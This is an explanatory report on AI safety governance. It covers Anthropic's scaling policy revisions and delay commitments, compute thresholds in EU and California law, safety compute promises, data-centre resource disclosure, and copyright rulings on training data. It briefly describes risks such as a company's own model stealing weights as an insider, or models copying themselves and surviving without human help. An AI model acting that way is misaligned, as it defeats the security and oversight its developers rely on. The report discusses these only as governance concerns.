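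Google DeepMind recommended a RAND security level for each threshold: SL2 for help with biological weapons, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that automate it. OpenAI listed types of control without naming a RAND level. Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the whole industry once models can replace the rare specialists needed to develop a novel weapon, or can dramatically accelerate AI research. In its own plan for novel weapons, Anthropic promises only protections at least as strong as those it already has for known weapons.

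A developer's own model could also steal model weights, since a model that can write code and reach internal systems is, for security purposes, an insider. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists weight security among the barriers against misbehaviour by the company's models when staff use them internally.

### Anthropic's promise, from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first policy, announced in September 2023, committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The policy sorted precautions into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modelled on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that could help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in as the dangers became clearer.

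Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, kept the central promise but loosened many of the rules supporting it. Anthropic replaced tests chosen in advance with a general duty to show that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also turned the threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help into a "checkpoint", which required more testing but no longer automatically triggered stronger safeguards, because it had concluded that such abilities, at the level first described, didn't warrant ASL-3.

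The first real trial of the original design came on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3 with the release of Claude Opus 4. The company could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not established that it had. It built new classifiers to meet the standard and later judged that doing so had been feasible at reasonable cost. This is the best evidence that the design could work.

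Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May, eight days before the activation, and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had previously excluded from its scope only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the biological danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a trick that works on the public product than through theft. That argument is reasonable, but given the timing, an outsider cannot easily tell whether Anthropic changed the standard because it had thought harder about it or because it was about to miss it.

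### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole structure of its policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead has two columns. One lists the company's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do. The other lists more demanding recommendations for the entire industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone.

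Two new documents partly replace the promise. Every three to six months, Anthropic issues a risk report explaining how dangerous it considers its models and why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. Outside reviewers must examine the report in some circumstances. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic describes as public targets rather than hard commitments.

A goal on the roadmap can still be quite specific. In February, Anthropic set itself the target of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for getting past its chemical and biological classifiers that was at least as good as all the participants in its reward scheme for outside hackers put together. Anthropic judged for itself whether it had succeeded. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing its automated system with the schemes it had run between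 April and September.

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. Thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade governments or other companies that a danger had arrived. The US government had shifted towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. And the highest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build, since RAND described SL5 as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic chose not to keep the old structure by making ASL-4 and ASL-5 easy to meet, because it thought this would defeat the purpose.

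These rest on the argument from the two-company table, and on the further point that a careful developer that stops alone can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

### When Anthropic would now delay

The remaining commitments to delay are in an appendix, and most of them depend on the term "highly capable". A model is highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

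| Situation | What Anthropic has committed to |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | Delay as needed until its own precautions match or exceed theirs |
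| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table leaves out the situation that worries people most, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic has no firm duty to delay in that situation, or if it cannot find out how careful its rivals are. The condition that *every* competitor must be careful is also hard to meet. If there are three rivals, and each independently has a 70 per cent chance of producing good enough evidence, the chance that all three do is only about a third.

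In game-theory terms, Anthropic has promised to be cautious if Beta is cautious, or if Beta is too far behind to matter. That is a sensible strategy in a Stag Hunt, but it requires some developer to be cautious first and show the others that it has been. If every developer adopted the same clause and waited for strong evidence about the others, they could all keep racing without breaking their promises.

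Anthropic has amended the policy four times since February. In April, version 3.1 added that the company might pause even outside the listed situations. Anthropic now writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

Version 3.3, in May, made the threshold for novel weapons stricter in one way and looser in another. The threshold previously covered only weapons far worse than COVID-19, and it now includes weapons about as bad. But a model must now be able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, whereas before it only had to give significant help to an expert-backed team. Some models that met the old threshold may therefore not meet the new one.

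Version 3.4, from July, requires Anthropic to say so when it has removed material from the public version of a risk report. It also guarantees fewer employees access to the full text, at least 200 instead of all staff with regular clearance. Its most important change concerned automated research.

### A threshold with a number in it

A model crosses the automated-research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, and the pace looks likely to accelerate further. Twice the normal rate means two years' progress in one, so if computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, their combined yearly gain would rise from ninefold to 81-fold (9 × 9).

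In Version 3.4, Anthropic decided that the threshold is not met if AI tools make research far faster than it would otherwise be but other sources of progress dry up, so the overall pace stays level. It reasoned that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a level trend may well stay level. The drawback is that a company could come to depend on AI for most of its research without meeting the threshold.

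In the August risk report, Anthropic judged that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted report. With the ninefold baseline, a factor of 1.97 would mean a gain of about 76-fold in a year, while doubling would mean 81-fold. No measurement of AI progress is nearly precise enough to distinguish the two. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed.

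On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market flotation that it had now met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Using forecasts makes sense, because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already over. But outsiders can check little, because Anthropic has not published the forecasts.

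Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, central records of all critical development work, systematic alignment assessments and public reporting on each. It doesn't by itself require a delay, which also depends on what competitors are doing.

Anthropic announced a delay on 30 November, but reports differ on what it delayed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve alignment and the security of the weights, and might extend the delay in January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause on the general release of new advanced models. Dario Amodei presented the decision as proactive. The decision shows that Anthropic is willing to wait when its policy doesn't clearly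 require it to, but the company can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes.

### Was a promise broken?

The case against Anthropic is that it promised to stop if its safeguards fell behind, then withdrew the promise when keeping it might soon have become expensive. The risk that competitors would race ahead was foreseeable in 2023 and was the reason for making a promise. A commitment that lapses when rivals are reckless gives the least protection when the danger is greatest. Employees may have joined the company, and legislators may have copied the framework's design, expecting the promise to hold.

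Anthropic's defenders can answer that it never broke the rule while it was in force. Nobody has shown that Anthropic trained or released a model past a threshold without the safeguards then required. It had always called the policy a living document, and it published its reasons with the new text. The old promise was also less absolute than both sides tend to suggest, because from October 2024 a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer was passing a threshold without equivalent measures and so endangering the world. To use this exception, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the risk publicly and press the US government for regulation.

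It is therefore more accurate to say that the promise was withdrawn than that it was broken, though the difference is small for somebody who relied on it. The reasons for the change explain why a company might continue when a reckless rival is equally advanced and stopping would achieve nothing, but not why it should set no limit on the risk from its own models beyond which it would stop whatever anyone else did. The Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed, call for such a limit, and it is hard to see how a firm duty to delay satisfies them if it depends on what competitors do.

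Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But the essay gives no way to measure whether that condition has been met, and nobody outside the company would check.

### OpenAI's clause

In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk landscape has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind was vaguer, warning in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

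OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's appendix both address competition, but their defaults are opposite. OpenAI keeps its safeguards in place until it finds that a rival has behaved badly, while Anthropic has no firm duty to delay until it finds that its rivals have behaved well or fallen behind. OpenAI's wording is therefore stricter when nobody knows what the rivals are doing, which is most of the time.

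OpenAI alone decides whether the clause's conditions hold, and one careless company could lead others to relax their safeguards in turn. If xAI released a risky model, a clause of this kind could allow OpenAI to relax its safeguards to slightly above xAI's, and then allow a third company to relax its own because OpenAI had.

### How to spot a weak framework

Words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "severe" are a warning sign in a threshold when the text doesn't specify how large an effect they refer to. A threshold is too vague if two honest experts could look at the same results and disagree about whether the model has crossed it, because the company will then in practice choose the answer.

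Numerical thresholds help only if they measure the right thing and are strict enough. Under its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI would deploy a model that answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about subjects such as biological weapons. This measures how often the model refuses, not how much it could help someone who got past the refusals. At just under that rate, a person who tried 50 questions could expect two or three answers. The framework also required a model to be dishonest in fewer than half the cases on a test called MASK, so a model that was often dishonest could still pass.

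Descriptions of safeguards can also be vague. In its plan for known biological weapons, Anthropic lists classifiers, access controls and "a number of noteworthy security controls". The last phrase would be useless alone, but Anthropic describes many of these controls elsewhere. A stronger entry states which attacker the safeguard should stop, how the company tested it and what failure rate the company accepts. xAI's framework did at least name an attacker, a motivated thief not working for a state.

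The amendment clause is often the most revealing part of a safety framework. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Frequent revision isn't bad in itself, since the technology changes quickly, and Anthropic publishes marked-up copies that show each change. But its board can approve a change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company need only publish the new text by the day it takes effect. A 60-day notice period would prevent any company from lowering a standard in the same week that one of its models was about to fail it, and would burden a careful company very little.

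## Counting, reporting and sharing out compute

The thresholds in a safety framework concern what a model can do, which takes months to test and can be disputed. The laws that decide which companies need a framework start from training compute, a cruder measure that a company can estimate before training begins. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and California at 10²⁶.

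### Working out the number

For a large language model, developers commonly use the approximation

C = 6ND

where C is the training compute, N is the number of active parameters (the weights that the model uses on each piece of text) and D is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words in its training material. The 6 comes from the arithmetic on each token. Each active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more operations when the training software works out how to adjust it.

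Training a model with 400 billion active parameters (4×10¹¹) on 40 trillion tokens (4×10¹³) takes 6 × 4×10¹¹ × 4×10¹³ = 9.6×10²⁵ FLOP, which is nearly ten times the EU's threshold but 4 per cent short of California's. If the developer then adds 10 per cent more training compute, the total rises to about 1.06×10²⁶ FLOP and the model crosses California's threshold.

The developer can check this against its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second, so 40,000 of them running at half that speed would perform 9.6×10²⁵ operations in about 56 days. If the hardware figure is much higher, the formula has probably left out some computation, such as a run that crashed and started again.

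In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) accepts either method, provided that the company believes its estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. For a reported 9.6×10²⁵, that allows a true figure from about 6.7×10²⁵ to 1.25×10²⁶. The margin makes little difference under EU rules, because the whole range is above the EU's threshold. California's threshold falls near the middle of the range, and SB 53 does not specify a margin of error.

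### What each law counts

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Line | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations |
| Included | As a rule, all compute that contributes to the model's abilities, such as fine-tuning and making synthetic data that stays private | The original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification |
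| Left out | Safety tests, failed experiments, reward models, and the training of a stronger model from which this one learned | No list of exclusions |
| Who gets the figure | The Commission, which the company must notify within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will | Not among the items that a company must publish with a new model |

New York's amended RAISE Act uses California's compute threshold and also counts compute used for later modifications, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

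These definitions can give different totals for the same model. Suppose the developer in the example skips the extra training but spends 5×10²⁴ FLOP having another model write practice problems that it never publishes. The EU total is then about 1.01×10²⁶, which has to include the compute spent on problems the company rejects. The text of SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), doesn't mention compute used to generate data, so the company's lawyers could argue that the figure is still 9.6×10²⁵. A developer this close to the threshold would be wise to assume that it has crossed it. The law also covers a company that has started a training run and *intends* to use enough compute, so a company can't wait for the final count before complying.

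Anyone who modifies another company's model can also take on EU duties. The usual test, explained in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that would be 3.2×10²⁵ FLOP, which very few customers could afford.

### Why legislators chose compute

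Among models of the same type, those trained with more compute strongly tend to be more capable. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* adds that compute is fairly easy to define and measure, and that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers, because models above it cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. A company can also calculate a model's training compute in advance, but it can't run biology tests on the model until it exists.

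The case for the particular numbers is much weaker. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, finds no strong technical basis for them. The Biden administration introduced the 10²⁶ threshold in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it, and three states have since copied it. Its supporters mostly defended it as a rough way to cover the next generation of models.

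Compute is also harder to verify in practice than in principle. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing regimes have no independent technical way to check that a reported figure is accurate or that a company has disclosed every relevant run, so outsiders have to estimate. The research group Epoch AI can do this well when a company publishes the number of parameters and tokens, as Meta did for Llama 3.1. Otherwise it often has to infer compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, an estimate for the example model could fall anywhere between 4.4×10²⁵ and 2.1×10²⁶, so an outsider could not tell whether SB 53 applied to it.

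### What the number misses

Training compute doesn't measure how long a model reasons before it answers. Models that reason step by step do better on many tasks when they generate more text first, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the EU, UK and earlier US federal thresholds didn't account for this. Ansari suggests that an ability which takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10²⁴ in one that uses more compute when it answers. These figures are illustrative and the real tradeoff varies by task, but extra compute at the time of answering can clearly replace some training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 reasoning model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics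 and was almost certainly trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Adding the compute spent on answers to the legal total would not solve this. Generating a token takes about two operations per active weight, a third of the compute needed to train on one. The example model would therefore match its training compute after generating 120 trillion tokens. A popular chatbot generating a trillion tokens a day would reach that point in four months, whatever people used it for, so the total would mostly measure popularity. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests instead keeping the 10²⁶ threshold for ordinary models and applying a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, to models whose later training lets them benefit from long reasoning.

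Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, opens another gap. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens uses 6×10²⁴ FLOP. That is below even the EU's threshold, the lower of the two, although the model's teacher may be far above both. The EU guidelines count the compute used to generate private training text for the smaller model, but not the compute used to train the teacher. New York's original act covered any model distilled from a frontier model. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how the 2026 amendments removed that clause along with a $100 million cost test. Dropping the cost test made the law broader and simpler, but dropping the distillation clause is harder to defend, since distillation is the cheapest way to get most of a dangerous ability.

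Better algorithms also weaken the compute thresholds. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take about 3.3×10²⁵ next year and 3.7×10²⁴ two years after that. By then, a developer could match today's model, which brings its developer under both laws, without reaching either law's threshold.

### How many models cross each line

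Meanwhile, companies keep spending more on their largest runs, so the lines catch more models each year.

| | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, estimate | About 30 | 2 |
| Start of 2027, forecast | Not given | About 30 (10 in a slow scenario, 80 in a fast one) |
| End of 2028, forecast | 165 (range 103 to 306) | 81 (range 45 to 148) |
| Start of 2030, forecast | Not given | More than 200 |

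The estimates for 2025 and 2028 come from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), and those for 2027 and 2030 come from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Both forecasts date from spring 2025. Epoch AI counts only notable models with a new training run of their own, so a law that counted each fine-tuned version as a separate model would cover more models.

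A compute threshold can therefore be too high for some models and too low for others. It misses a small distilled model that is good at hacking, and catches a large one that has fallen well behind the frontier. Missing the small model is the more dangerous error, though catching the large one creates paperwork for developers and takes up regulators' limited time.

The EU can amend its threshold without a new act of parliament, but it has been slow to do so. In February 2026 the Commission listed a review among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April it still hadn't committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had asked for one. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. In California,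 the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions in SB 53. The law requires it to consider whether outsiders could verify that a company is covered, which they can't do under the present definition.

### Capability, spending or size

An alternative is to regulate models for what they can do. Maldonado wants Congress to have a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, maintain a definition based on the relevant abilities. The EU already does this to a small extent, since a company whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations can try to show that it is less capable than the most advanced models. But somebody must test a model before anyone knows whether the rules apply, and a company that tests its own model has a reason not to do so thoroughly. Ball and Ramakrishnan make this objection and add that a model's abilities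 are hardest to establish during training, when some of the dangers may first appear.

Their own proposal is to regulate companies. The rules would apply to any developer that spent more than, say, $1 billion in a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. Spending changes less erratically than model design, and the rules could then cover risks that aren't tied to any one model, such as algorithm theft or sabotage by staff. A spending threshold would also cover well-funded start-ups that escape most of SB 53 because they have hardly any customers.

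A federal bill would combine these tests. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, it would keep the 10²⁶ threshold for models and count a developer as large if, over the previous three years, the developer took in over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. Because a developer has to meet both conditions, a secretive laboratory that sells nothing would still not count as large.

Spending shares a weakness with compute because both measure effort, and a company can reach the same ability with much less effort if it finds a more efficient method or distils a rival's model. It seems best to use compute and spending thresholds to determine who must test and report, since a company can calculate both beforehand, and to base the required precautions on the test results. A company below the thresholds should also have to report if its model scores near the frontier.

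The cloud companies that run the models are the natural place to monitor compute used to answer requests. Ansari rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting this compute and finds that the technology for fifteen is already in commercial use. None is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, and monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy, unlike monitoring a training run.

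### A fifth of the compute for safety

Compute is also what safety researchers most need and most often lack, because the company cannot use their chips to train or sell its next model. In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves, and promised it 20 per cent of "the compute we've secured to date" over four years.

The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that the team had at times been "struggling for compute". Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that the team never received close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

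It is hard to prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because there was no agreement on what total the promised fifth applied to. Suppose OpenAI had 100 chips in July 2023 and tripled its stock each year. Over four years it would have 100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700 = 4,000 chip-years to use. On a narrow reading, the promise covered a fifth of the original 100 chips for four years, or 80 chip-years, which is 2 per cent of the total. If it covered a fifth of everything, the team would get 800 chip-years. "Secured" might also include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received. Even on the narrow reading, though, OpenAI had to provide a steady supply from the start, which the team's members reportedly didn't get.

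In August 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the commitment as at least 20 per cent of computing resources for safety efforts "across the entire company". This sounds larger but may be easier to meet, because a company can count chatbot filters, or training a model to politely refuse requests, as safety efforts. It would have to do most of that work anyway to sell the product.

A promise that outsiders could check would need to settle these points:

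- **Share of what.** All the chip-hours that the company owns or rents, weighted by each chip's speed, so that it cannot give the safety team its oldest machines and count them as equals.
- **Used for what.** A published list of eligible work, with research on future risks counted separately from safeguards for current products.
- **Over what period.** Every quarter, because a four-year total lets the company put off the whole expense until the fourth year.
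- **Counted by whom.** An outside auditor who can read the logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips, and who may publish the result.

The company should also report requests that it refused, because a team's share of compute doesn't show whether it got what it needed. A team that needed only 5 per cent and got it is better off than one that received 20 per cent at times when nobody else wanted the chips. Legally required reports don't provide this information, since SB 53 doesn't require companies to report the share of compute used for safety, and the EU's figure for training compute specifically excludes testing and red-teaming.

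Reserving a fixed share of compute for safety is a crude rule, and some good safety work needs clever people more than chips. But if a company will not publish any figure, its staff and the public have to guess how it settles the conflict between safety and speed.

### Electricity and water

A company that has counted its chip-hours can estimate its electricity use by multiplying them by the power each chip draws. If each of the 40,000 chips in the earlier example draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the run needs 56 megawatts. Over 56 days that comes to about 75 gigawatt-hours, roughly what 7,000 American homes use in a year.

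Companies have preferred to publish figures per query, which look tiny. Altman wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, without explaining how OpenAI had measured it. Google published its method that August and reported that the median text prompt in its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours and 0.26 millilitres of water. A month earlier, the French company Mistral had reported 45 millilitres of water for a 400-token answer, over 170 times Google's figure. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in what each company counted. Google included the water that cools its data centres but not the water that power stations use to generate its electricity, while Mistral assessed the whole life cycle.

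These figures are little help in judging the strain on a particular town. A billion queries a day at 0.34 watt-hours would need an average of 14 megawatts, but developers are building sites that draw a gigawatt or more. The extra capacity is for training, for long reasoning and agent tasks that a median prompt doesn't represent, and for expected growth. Local figures are more useful, but they can be hard to get. The city of The Dalles in Oregon went to court to keep a newspaper from learning how much water Google's data centres used there. The city relented in 2022, and the records showed that the data centres had used 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's supply. Google now publishes water use for each site, and reported about a billion gallons at Council Bluffs, Iowa, for 2024. It doesn't separate the water used for AI from that used for search, video and its other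 services.

Households may also pay for the grid. When a utility builds lines and substations for a new data centre, it normally recovers the cost from all its customers over decades, and if the data centre closes early, the remaining customers pay the rest. Microsoft and Anthropic each promised in early 2026 to cover such costs for their own sites. In March, seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a White House pledge to pay for the power and grid equipment their data centres need. Checking such a promise requires knowing which upgrades it covers, for how many years, and whether the company still pays if it uses less power than it reserved. In 2025, Ohio's regulator set such terms in a binding tariff, which requires large new data centres in the utility AEP Ohio's territory to pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years.

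The EU requires developers to document a general-purpose model's known or estimated energy use, but they only have to show it to regulators who ask. Larger data centres also report their energy and water use to a European database, which publishes totals without naming sites. LexisNexis reports that the Commission listed energy reporting among the subjects to set aside in 2026, so more detailed rules for AI will have to wait.

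Companies object that publishing a site's power use would reveal to competitors how much computing they have, and that per-query figures go out of date within months. The second objection is a good reason not to write a per-query figure into law. The first has some merit for a site still under construction, but a large data centre is hard to hide. Yearly electricity and water figures for each site would cost very little to publish, since owners already read the meters to pay their bills, and would let a town plan its supply. They would also give regulators a rough check on reported compute. At the efficiency in the example, a site that averages 56 megawatts can perform at most about 6×10²⁶ operations in a year. Regulators could question a company that claimed a larger training run there that year, or one that reported only small runs at a site drawing a gigawatt.

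## Obtaining training data lawfully and documenting it

A developer needs an immense amount of text, images and code to train a model, and most of it belongs to somebody. Handling this material responsibly involves seven steps. In the table, the minimal standard is roughly the least a company can currently do without breaking a clear rule.

| Step | Minimal standard | Demanding standard |
|---|---|---|
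| List the sources | Broad types, such as web pages or licensed text | An entry for every dataset, including whatever other datasets went into it |
| Establish a right to use each | Obtain copies lawfully and rely on an exception to copyright | A licence or written legal basis for each source before training starts |
| Honour opt-outs | Obey robots.txt on the day of the crawl | Obey other clear refusals too, and check again before each training run |
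| Remove unlawful and personal material | Filter out known illegal images and pirate sites | Also remove private details, and publish how much the filters miss |
| Record what was used | Enough to fill in the official forms | A log that traces each document from its source to the training run |
| Publish a summary | The official forms | A search tool that covers individual works and web pages |
| Handle complaints | A contact address | A deadline for replies, removal from future training and an outside appeal |

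### Listing the sources

Training data comes from web pages, datasets compiled by others, licensed collections, users' conversations and text written by AI models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page and save what they find. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, points out that outsiders don't know how these crawlers choose pages, and cites research suggesting that such choices can favour older, well-linked English-language sites.

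Developers can easily lose track of who owns their training data when someone else compiled the dataset. Books3, a file of nearly 200,000 pirated books, circulated for years inside a popular research collection called the Pile. A developer that recorded only "the Pile" would have had an accurate list of its downloads, but the list would not have shown that they included pirated books.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

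A company can license a work, use one that is out of copyright, or rely on an exception. The main US exception is fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying (especially whether it is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose), the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. No US statute settles how this applies to AI training, so courts have been deciding the question.

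The most expensive case so far is a class action that Andrea Bartz and two other authors brought against Anthropic in 2024. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books from Books3 and two other online collections, Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror. It had also bought printed books in bulk, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) describes how Judge William Alsup separated these uses in June 2025:

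- Training Claude on the books was fair use, because it was highly transformative.
- Scanning books that Anthropic had bought was fair use, because each digital copy replaced a paper one that the company then destroyed.
- Keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not fair use, and the company's plan to train on some of them didn't excuse it.

The authors had not alleged that Claude reproduced their books for users, so the ruling left that question open.

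Anthropic had therefore won on training but still faced a trial over piracy. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work in cases of wilful infringement. Damages for the 482,460 works eventually covered could have ranged from $362 million to $72 billion, which explains why the company settled for $1.5 billion.

On 20 July 2026, a federal judge gave final approval to Anthropic's class action settlement over pirated books. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the payment is about $3,000 per work before costs and fees, and owners had claimed 440,490 of the works by April. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files but can keep the models. At $20 a copy, buying the books would have cost about $10 million, less than a hundredth of the settlement.

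The settlement pays nothing for most of the pirated copies Anthropic downloaded. The number of works it covers is about 7 per cent of the number of copies, partly because many were duplicates and partly because the class includes only books registered with the US Copyright Office by certain deadlines. Authors who never registered, including many outside the United States, get nothing. Those who are paid give up claims about past copying and training, but keep claims about Claude's outputs and anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. The deal is not a licence for future models, and it closed the case without setting a precedent, as The Next Web notes.

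### Later rulings

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in Meta's favour, but for a much narrower reason. The thirteen authors suing Meta had not produced evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. Chhabria thought that training without permission would often be unlawful, because a model can flood the market with competing works. Alsup had rejected that argument. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both decisions depended on the evidence in each case.

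The first US appeal court to consider AI training ruled against the developer. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 practice questions using Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law, and a lower court found that 2,243 headnotes had been copied. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the Third Circuit, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and held on 29 September 2026 that the copying was not fair use.

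Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), published by the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, may overstate the reach of the *Thomson Reuters* ruling. Ross was a direct competitor, and its tool only retrieved passages from existing judgments. The legal risk is clearest for a developer that trains a specialised product on the work of the company it hopes to replace.

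The larger test is the New York litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft, in which news publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that they were still waiting for a ruling in early November. The US government supports the fair-use defence. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found only 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats. That rate is very low, but it would still mean 1,200 in a billion chats. It also reflects what users happened to request, not what the model has memorised. Cooper and colleagues showed in 2025 that one of Meta's Llama models had memorised nearly all of the first Harry Potter book.

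European courts disagree about whether a model that has memorised a work contains a copy of it. On 4 November 2025, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs because its weights don't store them. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of nine songs' lyrics, which ChatGPT could reproduce nearly word for word. That output made the facts different from those in Getty's case, but a developer that sells one model in both Britain and Germany has to plan for the stricter ruling.

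The EU's highest court is considering the matter in *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian publisher's case about a chatbot's use of press articles. The European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026) expected the court's adviser to give an opinion on 3 September 2026, before the judgment. While such questions remain open, a careful developer would record which exception it relies on for each source and how it would manage without that source.

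### Honouring opt-outs

EU law lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the rights holder has opted out. The most common way to opt out is robots.txt, a text file that a website keeps at a fixed address. These two lines ask OpenAI's training crawler to stay away from the whole site:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

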